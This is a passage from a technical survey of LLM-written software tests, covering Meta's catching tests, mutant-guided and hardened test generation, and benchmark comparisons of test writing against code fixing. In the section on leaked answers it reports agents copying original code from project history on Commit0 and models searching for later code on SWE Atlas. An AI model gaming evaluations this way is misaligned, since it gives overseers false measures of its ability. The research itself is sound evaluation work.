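Suppose a programmer at the shop is adding express delivery. The model might list an accidental change to the free-shipping limit as a risk and write `test_50_pays_0`. If the programmer has typed `>` instead of `>=`, the test fails. Meta's system first asks the engineer about the change in behavior rather than showing the test. Here it might ask, "An order of 50 used to ship free and now costs 5 to ship. Is that expected?"

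A test that passes before a code change and fails after it is a candidate catch. The failure may be due to a bug, an intended change in behavior or a faulty test.

| Source of the tests | Tests generated | Candidate catches | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests that ACH would normally discard | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | not reported |
| TestGen-LLM, no coverage gain required | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
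| TestGen-LLM, coverage gain required | 1,440 | 14 (1.0%) | not reported |
| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
| Change treated as a bug | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Purpose and risks inferred | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |
| Total | 22,126 | 231 (1.0%) | |

When the model inferred the purpose and risks of a change, it produced candidate catches for about twice as many changes as when it treated the change as a bug. But most candidates were false alarms, often because the model had set up a mock incorrectly or written a test that required the code to call a particular function. Using language models and fixed rules to help sort the candidates reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%.

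Engineers confirmed eight bugs among the 41 candidates that reviewers sent them, which is the most direct evidence that the tests found real faults. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, so a success rate of one in five may well be worthwhile, especially since the system focuses on changes that Meta considers risky. With only 41 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%.

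The eight bugs are not a share of the 231 candidates in the table, because the 41 messages date from September and October 2025, while most of the comparison took place in November. The results show that catching tests can prevent serious failures, but not what proportion they prevent, because Becker and colleagues do not report how many bugs the tests missed in the same changes.

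## Experiments in getting models to write better tests

Meta's system produced more candidate catches when a model inferred the purpose of a change before writing tests. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar idea on whole methods. They had found that models shown faulty code write assertions that expect the faulty behavior, but if the code is hidden, they have to guess what it should do. So they replaced the code with a description of its intended behavior.

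### Describing the code instead of showing it

The procedure has two steps:

1. The model reads the code and writes a docstring, a comment that describes the intended behavior. The prompt warns that the code may contain bugs and tells the model not to quote it.
2. The model writes tests from a new prompt, in which the docstring replaces the body of the method. The rest of the class, including its fields and other methods, stays in the prompt.

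In a stronger version of step 1, the model first looks for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, then describes how the method would behave with those problems fixed.

These are averages over the same 13 model settings and 318 faulty Java methods as in the earlier experiment:

| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Methods whose bug the tests revealed | Methods with a fault-enforcing test |
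|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 | 62 |
| Faulty code, with instructions to look for bugs first | 54 | 66 |
| Faulty code and description | 52 | 61 |
| Neither code nor description | 55 | 29 |
| Description | 73 | 48 |
| Description written after looking for bugs | 87 | 42 |

The stronger version raised the share of methods whose bugs were revealed from 14% to 27%, with only one extra call to the model per method. It still did much worse than the models did with corrected code. About 5.0% of its individual tests revealed the bug, compared with 3.0% when the models saw the faulty code and 8.5% when they saw the corrected code.

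Giving the model the description alongside the code helped little, because the model can still copy its expected results from the code. Even with an instruction to look for bugs, its tests revealed 54 bugs when the code stayed in the prompt and 87 when the description replaced it.

One of the bugs is in JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. A method inserts tooltip text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without converting characters that a browser would otherwise read as code. The basic description stated that the text "should be properly escaped", which left escaping to the method's caller. The model then wrote three fault-enforcing tests and none that revealed the bug. After looking for bugs, the model wrote a description that required the method to escape the text itself, and five of the resulting tests revealed the bug.

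A description can also inherit the bug. Two people read all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote with the stronger version. Combining the two models gives these results:

| What the description did | Share of descriptions | Tests revealed the bug | Tests enforced the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct behavior | 55% | 39% | 7% |
| Neither corrected nor repeated the bug | 27% | 18% | 7% |
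| Repeated the bug | 18% | 18% | 41% |

Gemini repeated the bug in 15% of its descriptions and Qwen in 21%. Even when the description was right, the tests missed the bug about 60% of the time. A correct description is therefore not enough, because the model also has to choose an input that triggers the bug.

The fault in the shop code would be hard to catch this way, because a model that reads `total > 50` would probably write "orders over 50 ship free", and nothing in the function's name contradicts that. The procedure depends on clues outside the faulty lines, such as a descriptive name or a widely known convention. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that models may lack the knowledge to infer what private or highly specialized code should do.

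Descriptions caused few additional false alarms. With faulty code, the share of tests that asserted behavior found in neither the faulty nor the correct code rose from 16% to 18% under the stronger version. More tests revealed bugs, so the number of these false alarms per bug-revealing test fell from about 5.5 to 3.6. With correct code, the share of tests that failed or did not compile rose from 37.5% to 39.0%, while line coverage rose from 71% to 75%. Results differed widely between models, with failures rising from 31% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but falling from 43% to 36% for Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

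Descriptions also make it safer to let a model repair its tests. With descriptions in the prompt, three rounds of repair added about 36 fault-revealing tests and 18 fault-enforcing ones per setting. The same process added more fault-enforcing tests than fault-revealing ones when the prompt included the faulty code.

### Writing tests against surviving mutants

A surviving mutant can direct a model to a missing input or a weak assertion. Meta's ACH uses mutants in this way. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, went further with AdverTest, which sets a test-writing agent against a mutant-writing agent:

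1. The test writer produces a suite, and the mutant writer produces a set of one-line changes to the code.
2. The system runs the suite on every mutant.
3. For each survivor, the test writer tries to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.
4. The mutant writer adds mutants on lines that no test executes, and new variations on lines where mutants survived.
5. The agents keep taking turns up to a fixed limit, and the test writer goes last.

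With the shop's correct function, the `>` mutant that survives `test_60_and_20` would lead the test writer to add `test_50_pays_0`.

Chang and colleagues evaluated AdverTest on 200 bugs from Defects4J. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it detected 66.6% of them. HITS, which splits a long method into pieces and writes tests for each, detected 61.4%, and the older generator EvoSuite detected 44.4%. AdverTest cost $0.27 per method and HITS cost $0.41. With GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, AdverTest's lead over HITS was much larger, at 57.1% to 33.9%.

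The lead with DeepSeek is only about ten bugs. Chang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over HITS, but they pooled the results from both models, so the significance test does not establish a lead with DeepSeek alone.

Their experiment with parts of the system removed is more informative about why it works. It used GPT-OSS-120B and 50 of the bugs:

| Feedback to the test writer | Bugs detected, out of 50 | Line coverage |
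|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 69% |
| Lines that no test executes | 17 | 80% |
| Only the fact that some mutants survived | 20 | 78% |
| Surviving mutants from a traditional rule-based tool | 23 | 86% |
| Surviving mutants from the mutant-writing agent | 27 | 88% |

Coverage feedback raised line coverage by 11 or 12 points but exposed only four more bugs. Feedback about specific mutants roughly doubled the number detected. Whether a language model or a rule-based tool writes the mutants matters less, since the language model's advantage was four bugs, which could be chance.

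Mutants are more useful if they target gaps in the existing tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave models a small Python task, a correct solution and the task's basic tests, and asked for a faulty version that would pass those tests. They then ran a much larger test suite to check whether the fault was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 88% of 164 tasks when given the basic tests and on 12% without them. Only 4% of the mutants from a rule-based tool met the same standard.

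Targeting the gaps can also save time. With GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, each confirmed fault took about 37 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the rule-based tool. But Kiele and colleagues measured only the mutants, not whether a model could use them to write better tests. Their tasks were also much smaller than most real programs.

### Mutation feedback on faulty code

In their comparison, Chang and colleagues had every tool write tests from the fixed code, then ran those tests on the buggy version to see whether they failed. The detection rates therefore measure how well the tests would catch an old bug if it returned, not how well the tools find bugs that are already in the code.

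Working from the fixed code also helped the mutant writer. In another JFreeChart method, the fix calls `Math.max` to prevent a negative width. Two of the agent's 70 mutants removed or altered that call, which effectively recreated the old bug. Feedback from these mutants led the test writer to the right input.

A small Python experiment had the same advantage. AdverTest first detected seven of 12 bugs, then 11 after the researchers added mutants on lines that the tests executed but that had no mutants. For one bug, a useful mutant changed an error handler that is missing from the buggy version, so a developer with only the buggy code could not have obtained that mutant. The researchers also added the extra mutants after seeing what went wrong in Python, so 11 of 12 is probably optimistic for new bugs.

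On faulty code, the same feedback can push a model toward the wrong assertion. Suppose AdverTest starts from the shop's faulty function and `test_60_and_20`. The mutant writer changes `>` to `>=`, which happens to correct the program. The mutant survives because no test in the suite uses an order of 50. The test writer must then write a test that passes on the faulty function and fails on the corrected one, as `test_50_pays_5` does. A more persistent test writer would be more likely to produce that test.

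Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a tool given the buggy version would treat its behavior as expected, but did not measure how often this happens. The tool could guard against this by asking an engineer about the difference before adding the test, as Meta's catching system does.

### Hardening a test and a fix together

An agent that writes a test and a fix together may stop as soon as a lax test passes on a wrong fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* introduced CoHarden to make this less likely:

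1. The agent writes a test from the bug report before it is allowed to edit the program. The test targets the visible symptom, such as an error message or wrong output.
2. The agent writes a fix and revises the test, which must fail without the fix and pass with it.
3. A model makes up to 12 variants of the fix that are meant to be wrong. For example, a variant might hide the error message, repair only one of several affected cases, or return a prepared answer for the input in the test.
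4. The system runs the variants against the new test and the previous one. If more than 20% of them pass the new test but fail the previous one, the new test has become too lax, and the system restores the original test.
5. If the test has changed without becoming too lax, the process ends. Otherwise the agent receives feedback about the variants and tries again, for up to five rounds.

If the agent sees a variant of the shop's code that makes shipping free for everyone, it could respond by adding a test that an order of 20 is charged 5 for shipping.

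The main experiment used GPT-5-mini on 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Procedure | Issues fixed | Issues with a fail-to-pass test | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only | 58.9% | no test | $0.39 |
| Test and fix together | 61.4% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Test first, no hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% | not reported |
| Hardening, but no test first | 62.4% | 70.2% | not reported |
| CoHarden (test first, then hardening) | 69.4% | 78.9% | $0.84 |

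Writing the test first and hardening it each had little effect on the share of issues fixed, but doing both raised it by eight percentage points. Extra attempts alone do not explain the gain, because five rounds of ordinary self-revision fixed only 63.8% of the issues.

Hardening also reduced the share of fail-to-pass tests from 82.6% to 78.9%, because some tests then failed on the reference fix. By that measure alone, the procedure without hardening looks better, even though it fixed far fewer issues.

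CoHarden also helped stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fixed 78.7% of the issues, compared with 70.8% when the agent wrote the test and fix together. With GPT-5.4, it fixed 76.2% instead of 70.0%, but the share of fail-to-pass tests rose by only 1.4 points. Each additional fix cost about $3.50 with GPT-5-mini and about $52 with Claude Opus 4.5.

The variants can expose a lax test, but they cannot correct a misunderstanding that the test and the fix share. Suppose an agent reads the shop customer's complaint as a request to make shipping free for everyone. Its fix always returns 0, and its test expects shipping on an order of 20 to be 0. A variant that charges shipping on small orders would look wrong, and hardening would reinforce the test's rejection of it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* suggests that such shared errors may be one reason the gains level off after a few rounds. Writing the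 test first reduces the risk, but the same model still interprets the report for both the test and the fix.

CoHarden also has no other correct fixes to check tests against, so it cannot detect a test that is too strict because it requires some incidental detail of the agent's own fix.

### Training on tests that judge patches well

To improve the model itself, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, on 1.9 billion tokens of recorded attempts to repair software. They then added recordings of DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing tests, which they chose in one of two ways. The first was to keep recordings whose tests recognized the reference fix. The second also took into account how well the tests accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones. None of the training projects appear in SWEPatchTest or in the repair benchmarks.

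| Training | Reference recognition | Wrong-patch detection | Correct-patch acceptance | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 8.89% | 20.75% | 25.28% | 1.29% |
| Plus 2 billion tokens, chosen by reference fix | 39.26% | 59.00% | 43.98% | 2.26% |
| Plus 2 billion tokens, chosen by patches | 40.39% | 64.37% | 50.27% | 3.23% |
| Plus 4 billion tokens, chosen by patches | 41.20% | 72.14% | 51.62% | 3.88% |

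The joint score tripled, but only from eight to 24 of 619 tasks. The rise in correct-patch acceptance from 25% to 52% is more useful to a developer, especially since the tests also rejected far more wrong patches. The small model matched the joint score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose output it had learned from, and its tests accepted more correct patches.

Most of the improvement came simply from training on test writing. With the same amount of data, choosing examples by patches instead of the reference fix raised acceptance by about six points but added only six tasks to the joint score. Lu and colleagues tested each recipe against the repair-only model, but not the two selection methods against each other.

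The training also improved repair. With the largest set of test-writing examples, the average share of issues fixed rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.1% to 63.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 46.6% to 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Choosing examples by patches accounted for less than one point of the gain on each benchmark. The repair-only model received less training, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

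This approach takes a lot of computation to prepare, because each candidate test suite has to run on many patches. Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict, without running anything, whether a new test will work, add coverage and kill more mutants. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false positives, was 0.69 out of 1. That might be good enough for discarding weak examples with little computation, but many predictions are wrong. The predictions are also based on the assumption that the current code is correct, so they cannot identify a test that fails because it has found a bug.

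### Gains and what each method has to trust

| Method | Change in bugs revealed | Change in acceptance of correct code | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description instead of code | 45 to 87 of 318 methods | Failing tests rose from 37.5% to 39.0% | The model's inference about the code's purpose |
| Surviving mutants | 13 to 27 of 50 bugs | Not reported | The code under test |
| Joint hardening | 72.7% to 78.9% of issues | Measured only with the reference fix | The bug report and the model's reading of it |
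| Training on selected tests | 8.9% to 41.2% of issues | 25% to 52% of correct patches | The bug reports, and the official tests that label the patches |

(For joint hardening and training, "bugs revealed" counts issues with a fail-to-pass test.)

AdverTest's detection rate of 67% on Defects4J is much higher than the 27% that Zhao and colleagues reached with descriptions, but AdverTest had the corrected code. Of these methods, only descriptions have been shown to reveal more bugs when the model has neither a bug report nor a correct implementation. They are therefore the better choice for unchecked code, and mutants suit code that a team already trusts and wants to protect.

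There is less evidence about whether the tests accept correct code. Only the training experiment ran the tests on many different correct patches, and even the tests from the best version of the small model failed to accept almost half of them.

A team with a reliable written specification could use it instead of the generated description, which may repeat the bug. Zhao and colleagues leave a comparison with high-quality human-written specifications to future work.

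## Comparing the pace of test quality with that of code generation

New models may write better tests without any special prompting or training. Their scores for writing code have risen very quickly. Finding out whether their tests have improved as fast requires a reliable measure of progress in writing code, and scores for the tests the same models write on comparable tasks. Both are harder to find than the headline figures suggest.

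### The record on SWE-bench Verified

The top score on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and to 97% by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026), a software design benchmark. Agents improved along with models over that time, so the increase reflects both.

The 97% comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs almost every model with the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, so the scores mostly reflect the models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%, and its successors scored 78.2% (4.6), 82.0% (4.7), 88.6% (4.8) and 97.0% (Opus 5). OpenAI's scores rose from 69.0% for GPT-5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

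Most of the gain came from harder issues. Claude Opus 4.5 already fixed 88% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes of work, and Opus 5 fixed 98%. On the 42 issues rated at one to four hours, the rate rose from 40% to 90%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are too close to the maximum, so it has no entry for GPT-6 Astra.

The issues all come from a few Python projects. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, counted 231 from the web framework Django and 75 from SymPy, together 61% of the set.

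### The weak tests behind the scores

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the developers' fix for each task in ways that should change its behavior, then ran the original tests on the altered versions. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed every test.

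One of the tasks concerns two Django functions. `escape` replaces special characters in a text with codes, and `urlize` later reverses those codes when it turns web addresses into links. The developers changed the format of one code and updated both functions. A coding agent updated only `escape`, so `urlize` still used the old format. The developers' test checks only the output of `escape`, so the agent's incomplete fix counted as a success.

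The 77% is the share of tasks in which a wrong fix could pass, not the share of accepted fixes that are wrong. A language model wrote most of the altered versions that passed, after reading the tests and being told to get past them. Simple mechanical edits, such as swapping a comparison operator, passed in only 50 tasks. Some of the passing versions may also be harmless rewrites that the researchers' filters missed. A more cautious figure is 211 tasks (42%), for which Li and colleagues produced a new test that the developers' fix passes and at least one altered version fails.

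Developers' tests have much the same gaps as model-written ones. In a sample of 77 tasks with weak tests, the most common problem was too few inputs (56%), followed by untested paths through the fix (19%) and weak assertions (17%).

To see how much the gaps inflate scores, Li and colleagues reran the fixes of ten leading agents with their new tests added. *SWE-ABS* did something similar with 11,041 accepted fixes from 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of them. Here are the results for five of the agents that appear in both studies:

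| Agent | Original tests | With tests from Li and colleagues | With tests from *SWE-ABS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The two corrections differ by a factor of about two, and there is reason to treat the larger as an upper estimate. *SWE-ABS* inspected its tests by hand and found 53 tasks in which the tests required some detail of the developers' own fix. It corrected these tests, but excluding the 53 tasks reduces the average drop from 14.6 points to 11.2.

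Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One issue asks for a change in how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The developers' fix converts the password to text in case someone has stored it as a number. *SWE-ABS* counts 25 fixes as wrong because they lack this conversion, which the issue does not request.

Most of the progress remains even after the larger correction, which still leaves a rise from 4.4% to about 62%. Neither study regraded the models of 2026. If one in five of their accepted fixes were also wrong, the 97% would drop to about 78%, and the gain since December 2025 would shrink from 18 points to about 14. Weak tests are a bigger problem when comparing two similar models. The agent ranked first on the original tests dropped to fifth on the tests from *SWE-ABS*.

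### Leaked answers

The developers' fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training or find them while it works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and estimates that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors. That is 25 to 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least ten flawed ones. Lax tests, a lucky guess at an unclear requirement, or knowledge of the developers' fix could explain that.

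Scores are lower on newer issues. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 76.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but 56.5% in the December 2025 round of SWE-rebench, which uses recent issues. Part of that 20-point gap may come from memorization of the older issues, but the newer ones may also be harder.

The evidence that agents look up answers during a task is clearer. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild the missing code of a real project. Some agents copied the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 points. The percentages fit a set of only 16 tasks, so 12.5 points would be two tasks. A drop that small could be chance for any one model, but all five scores fell.

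Leaks inflate scores on test-writing benchmarks as well as coding benchmarks. Scale Labs had to change the tasks in its *SWE Atlas* (2026) leaderboard in July 2026 because models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to search for the projects' later code. However, SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has had more time to leak because it has been public for longer than most test benchmarks.

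### Fixes and tests by the same agents

Comparing a coding record on one benchmark with test scores on another leaves too much uncontrolled. It is better to have the same models do both jobs in the same setting. Microsoft's BC-Bench comes close to this. It draws on issues in the company's business software, which developers extend in a language called AL. One leaderboard grades tests that reproduce an issue, and Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard grades fixes. These are the four models that GitHub Copilot's agent ran on both:

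| Model | Issues reproduced by a test | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 44.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 45.3% | 55.8% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, scores rose by 14.9 points for test writing and 7.1 points for bug fixing. Test writing also improved faster when measured by failures, which fell by 27% for tests and 18% for fixes. Tests became more dependable too, with the share of issues reproduced in all five runs rising from 20.8% to 37.6%. The share of issues fixed in all five runs rose from 38.6% to 45.5%.

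Opus 4.6 took almost three times as long as Opus 4.5, so extra effort may account for some of its gains. But the factor was the same on both tasks, so the extra time is unlikely to explain why the tests improved more than the code.

Microsoft also used different versions of the benchmark, 0.1.0 and 0.2.0, to evaluate the two models' test writing. Opus 4.5 scored 58.4% and 59.8% on the bug-fixing task in these versions, so the change probably made little difference. The published confidence intervals are only a few points wide because they reflect variation between runs. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 100 issues, and a different set could give noticeably different results.

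OpenAI's two models show no such progress. The newer one scored slightly higher at writing tests, by less than the margin of error, and five points lower at fixing bugs.

The choice of coding benchmark matters as much as the choice of test benchmark. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 1.8 points. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder issues, Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a rise from 51.4% to 56.7%, or 5.3 points, although Anthropic's own figures rose by only 1.8. Comparing the BC-Bench tests with SWE-bench Verified alone would suggest that tests had improved eight times as fast as code.

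In a study of bugs in 11 Python projects, the best score for writing tests was even higher than the best score for fixing bugs. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, searched for commits in which a developer named the earlier change that had caused a bug. They confirmed each case by running the developers' tests on both versions, then gave 83 of the bugs to three agents with ten models. The best combination of agent and model for fixing bugs fixed 68.7% of them, and the best combination for testing wrote a successful regression test for 77.1%.

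That is a difference of seven bugs, but the testing task was easier in one important respect. For that task, the agent received a specification of the correct behavior and the change that had introduced the bug, whereas for the repair task it received only a description of the symptoms. The result shows that tests can score as well as fixes, but a fair comparison would give the agent the same information for both tasks. Different combinations of model and agent led on each task, so a combination that does well on one may not do well on the other.

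The OpenHands Index supports that last point, since Michelini and Neubig found that Claude was far ahead at testing but had close rivals at fixing issues. The index uses one agent for both tasks, so it would be the best available source for comparing their pace if it reported each task's scores separately over time. In a June 2026 snapshot on Hugging Face, the average score for Claude Opus rises from 60.6 for version 4.5 to 71.9 for version 4.8, but the average covers five kinds of task, and the agent software changed between those runs.

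### Test writing across seven models

*SWE Atlas* covers more generations of models than BC-Bench. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, introduced it with 90 test-writing tasks alongside others on answering questions about code and reorganizing it. An agent receives a working project with some important tests missing and a short description of the behavior to test. Its answer has to meet three conditions:

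- The agent's list of its new tests is accurate.
- All the tests pass on the project, and all of them fail once the graders remove the relevant code.
- The tests cover every required case on a checklist by human experts, as judged by a language model.

Here are its scores beside those of the same models on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Test writing (*SWE Atlas*) | Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) |
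|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.9% | 96.2% |

Over four versions, Claude gained 25.5 points at writing tests, more than it gained at fixing bugs. OpenAI's models gained 18 points at fixing bugs but almost nothing at writing tests. GPT-6 Astra then reached 50.7% on *SWE Atlas*. Even that improvement is uncertain, because each of these test-writing scores has a margin of error of about six points either way.

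The Claude series calls for caution. The two newest models ran at a very high reasoning setting that the leaderboard does not list for the two older ones. The tasks also changed in July, partway through the series. The test-writing scores come from runs with each developer's own agent, while the bug-fixing scores come from runs with mini-SWE-agent. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may be too low, because Scale Labs attaches a note to it about refused requests being counted as failures.

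*SWE Atlas* is also a loose measure of fault detection because it removes the code under test, a much cruder change than an ordinary mutant. If someone deleted the shop's `shipping` function, `test_no_assertion` would crash and meet the second condition. The checklist keeps such a test from earning credit. Most failures occur on the checklist, usually because a required case is missing. The scoring also penalizes extra tests unrelated to the task, so a model can do well with a few well-chosen tests, whereas TestSuiteBench rewards a large suite.

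### How the scale changes the answer

TestSuiteBench has agents write both a program and its tests from the same specification, so the tasks match. It includes two OpenAI models released about two months apart, GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Which of their two skills improved faster depends entirely on how one does the arithmetic:

| | Mutation score of the tests | Share of reference tests that the programs pass |
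|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gain in percentage points | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Reduction in failures | 20% | 44% |
| Increase in the odds of success | 1.66 times | 1.91 times |

Tests improved about twice as fast as code in percentage points, but Sol's programs already passed 86.9% of the reference tests, so they could gain at most 13.1 points. Code improved faster when measured by the relative drop in failures. The share of reference tests failed fell by almost half, from 13.1% to 7.3%, while the share of mutants missed fell by a fifth, from 62.3% to 49.9%.

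The odds (successes divided by failures) are a compromise that allows for the limits at 0% and 100%. They rose from 0.61 to 1.00 for the tests and from 6.6 to 12.7 for the programs. By this measure the programs improved slightly faster, but the difference is too small to matter with a single pair of models.

Which of these scales is right depends on the question. Counting failures suits a company that wants to know how many faults will still reach its customers, while percentage points suit someone who wants to know how much more of a specification the tests now protect. A claim that tests are "falling behind" or "catching up" means little unless it states the scale.

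Some of the improvement in tests also came from spending more. Egashira and colleagues ran Sol at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Mutation score | Cost per specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 31.3% | $0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 37.7% | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest tested | 46.5% | $2.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 50.1% | $2.18 |

At roughly equal cost, Astra's lead is 3.6 points instead of 12.4, so spending more on the older model would have achieved about 70% of the apparent gain. Extra spending may have improved the programs too, but the published comparison of effort levels covers only the tests, so the 5.8-point gain can't be recalculated at equal cost.

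### Three explanations for the lower test scores

Recent models usually score lower on test benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. Test writing may be improving more slowly than code generation, or the scores may be lower because test benchmarks are newer and were built to be hard. Both skills may also be rising together from different starting levels. The data would look different under each explanation.

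If test writing is lagging, the same models should improve more slowly at writing tests than at writing code, and the gap should widen with each generation. OpenAI's models fit this pattern well on *SWE Atlas*, where they improved greatly at fixing bugs but hardly at all at writing tests. Claude Opus 5 also fits it. Its tests on SWEPatchTest were stricter than those of Opus 4.8 but no better overall at telling correct patches from wrong ones, while its score for fixing issues on SWE-bench Verified was 8.4 points higher. The Claude models' results on BC-Bench are evidence against a lag, because the gap between their fixing and testing scores shrank from 14.3 points to 6.5.

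If models score low on test benchmarks simply because those benchmarks are harder, they should also score low on new coding benchmarks, and older test benchmarks should be nearly solved. Both are largely true. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks on Senior SWE-Bench, a newer coding benchmark, when graded only on whether the program behaved correctly. That is far below its 97% on SWE-bench Verified and almost identical to its 62.2% for test writing on SWE Atlas. On SWT-Bench Verified, an older test benchmark, the best system had already reached 84% by September 2025.

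*SWE Atlas* checked that its tasks were difficult enough, and SWEPatchTest removed easy ones. SWE-bench Verified looks easy today partly because it is old. When models could fix only a few percent of its issues, that score would have given no reason to call code generation the more advanced skill.

But hard tasks cannot fully explain the gap, because a large gap remains in TestSuiteBench, where the programs and the tests come from the same specifications. The unusually narrow mutants explain only part of that gap.

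**If both skills are rising from different levels,** models that are better at one should usually be better at the other, and new versions should improve at both. On TestSuiteBench, the six models rank in almost the same order for tests as for programs:

| Model | Mutation score | Programs' pass rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% | 36.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% | 42.6 |
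| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 86.2% | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 66.8% | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% | 46.1 |

The gap does not widen steadily as models improve. The two models that write the best programs have smaller gaps than the two just below them, though this is partly because a pass rate above 90% has little room to rise. The Claude models also fit this explanation on BC-Bench and *SWE Atlas*. OpenAI's models do not, and neither does the finding by Shi, Zeng and colleagues that different models lead at repair and at testing.

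These explanations can all be partly true. The age and design of the benchmarks probably account for much of the difference in level. The pace of improvement differs more between developers than between testing and coding. Anthropic's models improved at both. The results for OpenAI's models vary across the three sources. Test writing barely changed on BC-Bench or between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol on *SWE Atlas*, but it improved markedly from Sol to Astra on TestSuiteBench, mostly at a higher cost. Training models specifically to write tests could produce such differences between developers, but this evidence does not cover the companies' training methods.

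### Why no long record of fault detection exists

The comparisons above span months, whereas the record for fixing issues spans years. An equivalent record for tests would require running many generations of models on the same tasks with the same agent, and measuring the faults their tests catch.

One obstacle to this comparison is low demand for measurements of test writing. *SLR-Eval* examined the announcements of 39 leading models between October 2025 and October 2026 and found that they used 26 software benchmarks. In 24 of these, the model receives a specification and is graded only on whether its code meets that specification. Model developers therefore have little reason to run a test-writing benchmark at each release, so outside groups have to do it.

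The measures of test quality have also changed. Early studies of generated tests mostly reported coverage, and strong models soon came close to the maximum on simple code. Since 2024, SWT-Bench has counted tests that reveal a known bug, but its leaderboard mixes new models with new agents. Most benchmarks that run whole test suites against many faults or patches in large projects date from 2026.

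Benchmarks of test quality also take more work to build and run than benchmarks of code generation. SWE-bench needs only the developers' existing tests to grade a fix, but researchers grading a test suite need a correct program and a collection of faulty ones, and they have to run the suite on each. TestSuiteBench has results for six models, whereas Vals AI lists 88 combinations of model and agent on SWE-bench Verified.

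Researchers can fill in some of the history by running old models on new tasks. MultiFileTest did this for coverage, going back to GPT-3.5, but without a mutation score. A benchmark that grades both code and tests on the same issues would be a good starting point for a longer series. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) scores an agent's fix and its tests separately. The tests must fail on the faulty code, and those that "merely mirror the code" get low marks.

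Keeping the tasks fixed also causes a problem, because answers leak as a benchmark ages. Scale Labs changed its tasks to stop models from looking up solutions, and Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and blocks network access before a run. Epoch also upgraded its agent and test environment in February 2026, which raised scores significantly, so its default chart now omits results from before the upgrade. Such changes make new scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with old ones, and the same tradeoff would apply to a benchmark of test writing.
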